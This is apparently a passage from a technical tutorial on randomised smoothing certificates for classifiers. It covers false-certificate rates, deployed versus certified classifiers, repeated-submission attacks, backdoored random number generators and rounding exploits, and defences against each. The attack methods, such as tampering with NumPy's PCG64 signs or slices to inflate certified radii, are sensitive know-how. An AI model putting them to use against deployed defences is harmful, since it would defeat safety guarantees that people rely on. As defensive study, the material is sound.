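Requiring 1,000 certificates to hold simultaneously lowers the largest radius that votes can certify. With 100,000 unanimous draws, the one-against-rest radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

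A test-set average doesn't need this correction, because a few false certificates barely change it. Cohen and colleagues call their published percentages "approximate" certified accuracy because some of the certificates may be false. They explain how to compute a proven lower limit from such a percentage, but don't do so in their experiments because the difference is negligible when α is small. They certified 500 ImageNet pictures at α = 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and the probability of five or more is about 0.02%. The true certified accuracy is therefore very unlikely to be more than 0.8 percentage points below the published one. For the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, the corresponding margin is about 0.2 points.

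The failure probability α bounds the chance of a false certificate for each input tested, so the share of issued certificates that are false can be larger than α. Suppose a system tests 1,000 inputs for robustness at a large radius with α = 0.001 and certifies only 20. The guarantee still allows one expected false certificate per 1,000 inputs, which could be one of those 20. Applications that rely on rare certificates may therefore need a smaller α.

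### The certified classifier and the deployed one

The certificate applies to the classifier that picks the label with the highest expected score. Nobody can run that classifier, so the deployed system re-estimates the scores from new draws at each query and can pick a different label by chance, even when the certificate is true.

This matters most near the edge of the certified radius. Suppose a flat boundary separates two labels, so that the formula for Gaussian noise gives the exact radius. An input whose top label has a vote probability of 0.841 then has a radius of σ. A perturbation of 0.9σ towards the boundary lowers that probability to 0.54. The certified classifier still returns the same label, but a deployed system that takes the label with the most votes from 100 draws returns the other one about 21% of the time.

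Lecuyer and colleagues blur the two classifiers in their Proposition 2, which extends the PixelDP condition from exact expected scores to sampled ones. They state there that the classifier based on the sample means is robust with probability at least η. Write m_A(x) and m_A(x′) for the winner's sample means at the original and the perturbed input. The proof in their appendix starts from

m_A(x′) ≥ (m_A(x) − δ)/e^ε,

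and cites the privacy inequality for it. But the privacy inequality, by way of the stability bound, gives this relation only for the expected scores μ_A(x′) and μ_A(x). Setting x′ = x shows that it can't hold for sample means. With δ = 0 and ε close to zero, it would require a second batch of draws to average at least as high as the first, which happens about half the time. They make the same substitution for the rivals at x′.

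Writing μ for m at the perturbed input repairs the proof, and what it then proves is a guarantee for the expected-score classifier. To cover the deployed one as well, we need a second set of intervals, this time at x′. If all K sample means at x′ are within t of their expected scores, the winner keeps the highest sample mean whenever

l_A > e^(2ε) · u_B + (1 + e^ε)δ + 2te^ε.

In the running example with Laplace noise, Hoeffding intervals and 1,000 draws at each input, the extra term lowers the largest ε from 1.01 to 0.78. The total failure probability for one query is 2α, with α from the draws at x and α from the draws at x′.

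Cohen and colleagues address the gap by letting the system abstain. The fair-coin test in their prediction procedure is valid at any input, perturbed or not. If the certificate is true and x′ lies within the radius, then with probability at least 1 − α the procedure at x′ either returns the certified label or abstains.

The attacker can then aim for abstention. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius can leave the winning label's probability just above one half, so the procedure abstains at a high rate. The two ways of predicting compare as follows for the perturbation of 0.9σ above, with α = 0.001.

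| Draws at the query | Most votes: wrong label | With abstention: no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 79% |
| 10,000 | almost never | almost never |

They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner leads by some margin. With two labels and 1,000 draws per query, subtracting about 0.22σ from the radius is enough to keep abstentions below 1%.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, tested the deployed system with black-box attacks, which need only the system's answers. The smoothing settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that defeated the attacks while preserving accuracy. So a designer who tunes the noise for the largest certificates may not get the best practical defence.

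### Submitting the same input again

Lecuyer and colleagues note that sampling leaves an attacker a small chance of getting a false certificate, and that the attacker can increase that chance only by submitting the same input many times or gaining control of the source of randomness.

If an application acts only on certified predictions, an attacker can resubmit a picture whose prediction isn't robust until an unlucky batch of draws certifies it. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false certificate in M submissions is at most Mα. If each submission has the full 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time with 100 submissions and half the time with 693. The actual chance per submission is usually smaller because the bounds are conservative, especially Hoeffding's.

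Giving each submission a failure probability of α/1,000,000 covers a million attempts at the attack and takes only 2.4 times as many draws as covering one. A system could also store its first answer and return it whenever the same picture is submitted again, but an attacker can get around that by changing one pixel by one brightness step.

Repeated submissions affect the deployed prediction much more than the certificate. In the example with 100 draws and a 21% error rate, ten submissions have about a 90% chance of producing the wrong label at least once. The abstaining procedure also limits this risk, since each submission then returns a wrong label with probability at most α.

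### When the noise isn't what it should be

Every bound so far assumes independent draws from the stated noise distribution. Software takes its noise from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. An attacker who knows the seed in advance can choose an input that depends on the noise. They can run the procedure offline on many candidate pictures and submit one for which that noise gives a false certificate.

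An attacker who can alter the generator has more power. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy converts each one into a Gaussian number. Eight bits determine a horizontal slice of the bell curve, one bit determines the sign, and the remaining 55 determine the position within the slice. Changing any of these groups of bits distorts the distribution of the resulting numbers.

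They certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 0.25, 10,000 draws and α = 0.001, and compared each radius with the radius the unmodified generator gave. The table covers the pictures for which both versions predicted the same label.

| Change to the generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign made positive | 28% of pictures | 81 |
| Some signs made positive (weakest version) | 9% | 18 |
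| Slice always moved towards zero | 26% | 41 |
| Slice sometimes moved towards zero (weakest version) | 7% | 6 |

A third attack, on the 55 position bits, inflated the radius this much for at most 4% of pictures.

The factor of 81 is less serious than it sounds because the true radius of that picture was below 0.01, given that no radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 draws and σ = 0.25. The percentages in the middle column are more informative. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier and found a successful perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of pictures, and within twice the radius for 53%. A radius that is 1.5 or 2 times too large can therefore include a successful attack.

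Making every sign positive works because it removes much of the randomness. Each pixel's noise has a mean of 0.80σ and a standard deviation of only 0.60σ. The picture is brighter and less noisy, which probably makes the votes more consistent, but the radius formula still uses the full σ. Taking more draws doesn't help, because the interval correctly bounds the expected score under the wrong noise.

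Attackers can also shrink the radius, so that the defender wastes computation or rejects a sound prediction. Replacing the Gaussian noise with another distribution also inflated many radii, but some replacements were easy to notice. With uniform noise, for example, the number of correctly classified pictures fell from 374 to 140, while the altered generators left accuracy close to normal.

Standard tests can miss the tampering when they are run on short sequences. Three of the 15 tests for random number generators published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) detected even the weakest attacks in the table when Dahiya and colleagues ran them on sequences of a million bits. But the attacks became detectable only above 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100. A normality test on 5,000 of the resulting Gaussian numbers detected all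 the sign and slice attacks except the weakest slice attack.

Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the distribution that the application uses, with about 100,000 samples and several different normality tests, because no single test reliably caught every attack. Constant testing is impractical, since the NIST suite takes hours. They also want designers of critical systems to treat the code that shapes the noise as security-critical and inspect it for backdoors. To show that an attacker could plausibly have access to the generator, they cite the US National Security Agency, which got a backdoored generator into a standard and from there into a widely used cryptography library.

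### When rounding breaks the proof

Certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched systematically for rounding errors an attacker could use and found perturbations that changed the prediction even though a certificate ruled them out. The attacks worked on neural networks with conservative certificates and on linear classifiers, whose certificates should be exact. The rounding errors they exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³.

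Randomised smoothing has its own rounding problem. The proof compares the noise around x with the same noise around x′, and assumes that any noisy value one input can produce is also possible for the other. Rounding can break this assumption. If a computer keeps three significant digits, for example, adding noise of 0.0432 to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.0432. Reaching 0.0432 from 0.5 would take noise of −0.4568, which the computer can't produce because it has four significant digits. A network that reads the last digit could therefore rule out 0.5 as the original pixel value, however much noise there was. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do this, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any network.

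*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes an experiment that exploits such rounding. It also discusses treating the rounding error as a second attacker who slightly alters every noisy picture. The alterations are tiny in single precision but possibly noticeable in half precision, the 16-bit format, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about an eighth of a brightness step apart. But this approach would require certifying a deep network against those alterations, and randomised smoothing relies on no assumptions about the network that would make this possible.

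If the noise were added exactly, rounding the result would be harmless, because we could count the rounding as one more layer of the network. In practice, the noise also contains rounding errors. The paper proposes a sound procedure that takes the noise sampler into account. It cites Ilya Mironov's 2012 attack, which broke differential privacy guarantees by exploiting the standard way of generating Laplace noise. PixelDP's Laplace version depends on the same kind of sampler.

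Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a fix. The program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each intermediate result, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower limit for the radius.

### Networks that are already random

Some networks are random even without added noise. A Bayesian neural network, for example, draws its weights from a distribution each time it runs. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers these networks because it applies to any "deterministic or random" base classifier. Each draw then includes fresh noise and fresh internal randomness, and the vote probability is an average over both. If someone samples the weights once and reuses them for every draw, the certificate covers only the network with those weights.

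Averaging causes a different problem when the output is a quantity instead of a label. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that predicts the path of an oncoming car, which may turn left or wait. The average of the two paths is one that no driver would take, so Figueiredo et al. smooth each group of similar outputs separately.

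1. Run the network many times with fresh noise and fresh internal randomness, and sort the outputs into M clusters.
2. Draw a box around most of each cluster, and divide the whole output space into M cells by assigning each point to its nearest box.
3. On a new batch of draws, count how many outputs fall into each cell and each box. Compute a lower and an upper Clopper–Pearson limit for the probability of each cell, and a lower limit for each box.
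4. Shift each limit by r/σ inside Φ, as in the Gaussian certificate, to cover every perturbation up to r.
5. To make a prediction, take a smaller number of draws, discard the extreme values in each cell and average the rest. Then pick one of these averages at random, in proportion to the number of draws in its cell.

Step 3 applies the union bound to 3M limits. Each limit has a failure probability of at most α/(3M), so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − α. With two clusters and α = 0.001, that is about 0.00017 per limit. The new batch is needed because the earlier draws determined the boxes.

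From these limits, Figueiredo and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed prediction at any x′ within distance r falls into one of the chosen boxes. This probability is over the draws in step 5, so their theorem, unlike PixelDP's, covers the predictor with its finite number of draws. Discarding extremes strengthens the bound considerably. Suppose we have one cluster, 30 draws, and a 90% chance that each draw lands in the box. The untrimmed average is guaranteed to be in the box only if all 30 draws are, which has a 4% chance. Discarding the six highest and six lowest values in each coordinate keeps the average in the box as long as no more than six draws miss it, which has a 97% chance.

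They tested the method on 200 situations from a driving simulator, in which a car was to go ahead if the predicted probability that the other driver would wait was above 95%. Both drivers would have gone in 5 cases with clustered smoothing, 15 with plain averaging and 33 with trimmed averaging without clusters. In a task where a drone flies between obstacles, they report a 90% lower collision rate than with trimmed averaging. The reduction was smaller in the simulation they illustrate: 10 of 100 flights crashed with clustered smoothing, 41 with trimmed averaging and 36 with no smoothing.

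The drone's guarantee covers a single decision by the controller. A flight consists of many decisions, so a guarantee for a whole flight would need a further correction, as with the 1,000 inputs above. In a footnote, Figueiredo and colleagues mention a subtler problem that arises in deployment. They build the cells from draws around x, and the theorem requires the same cells at every nearby x′. A deployed system that receives only the perturbed input x′ would build its cells around x′ instead, so the bound computed at x would not apply to its prediction.
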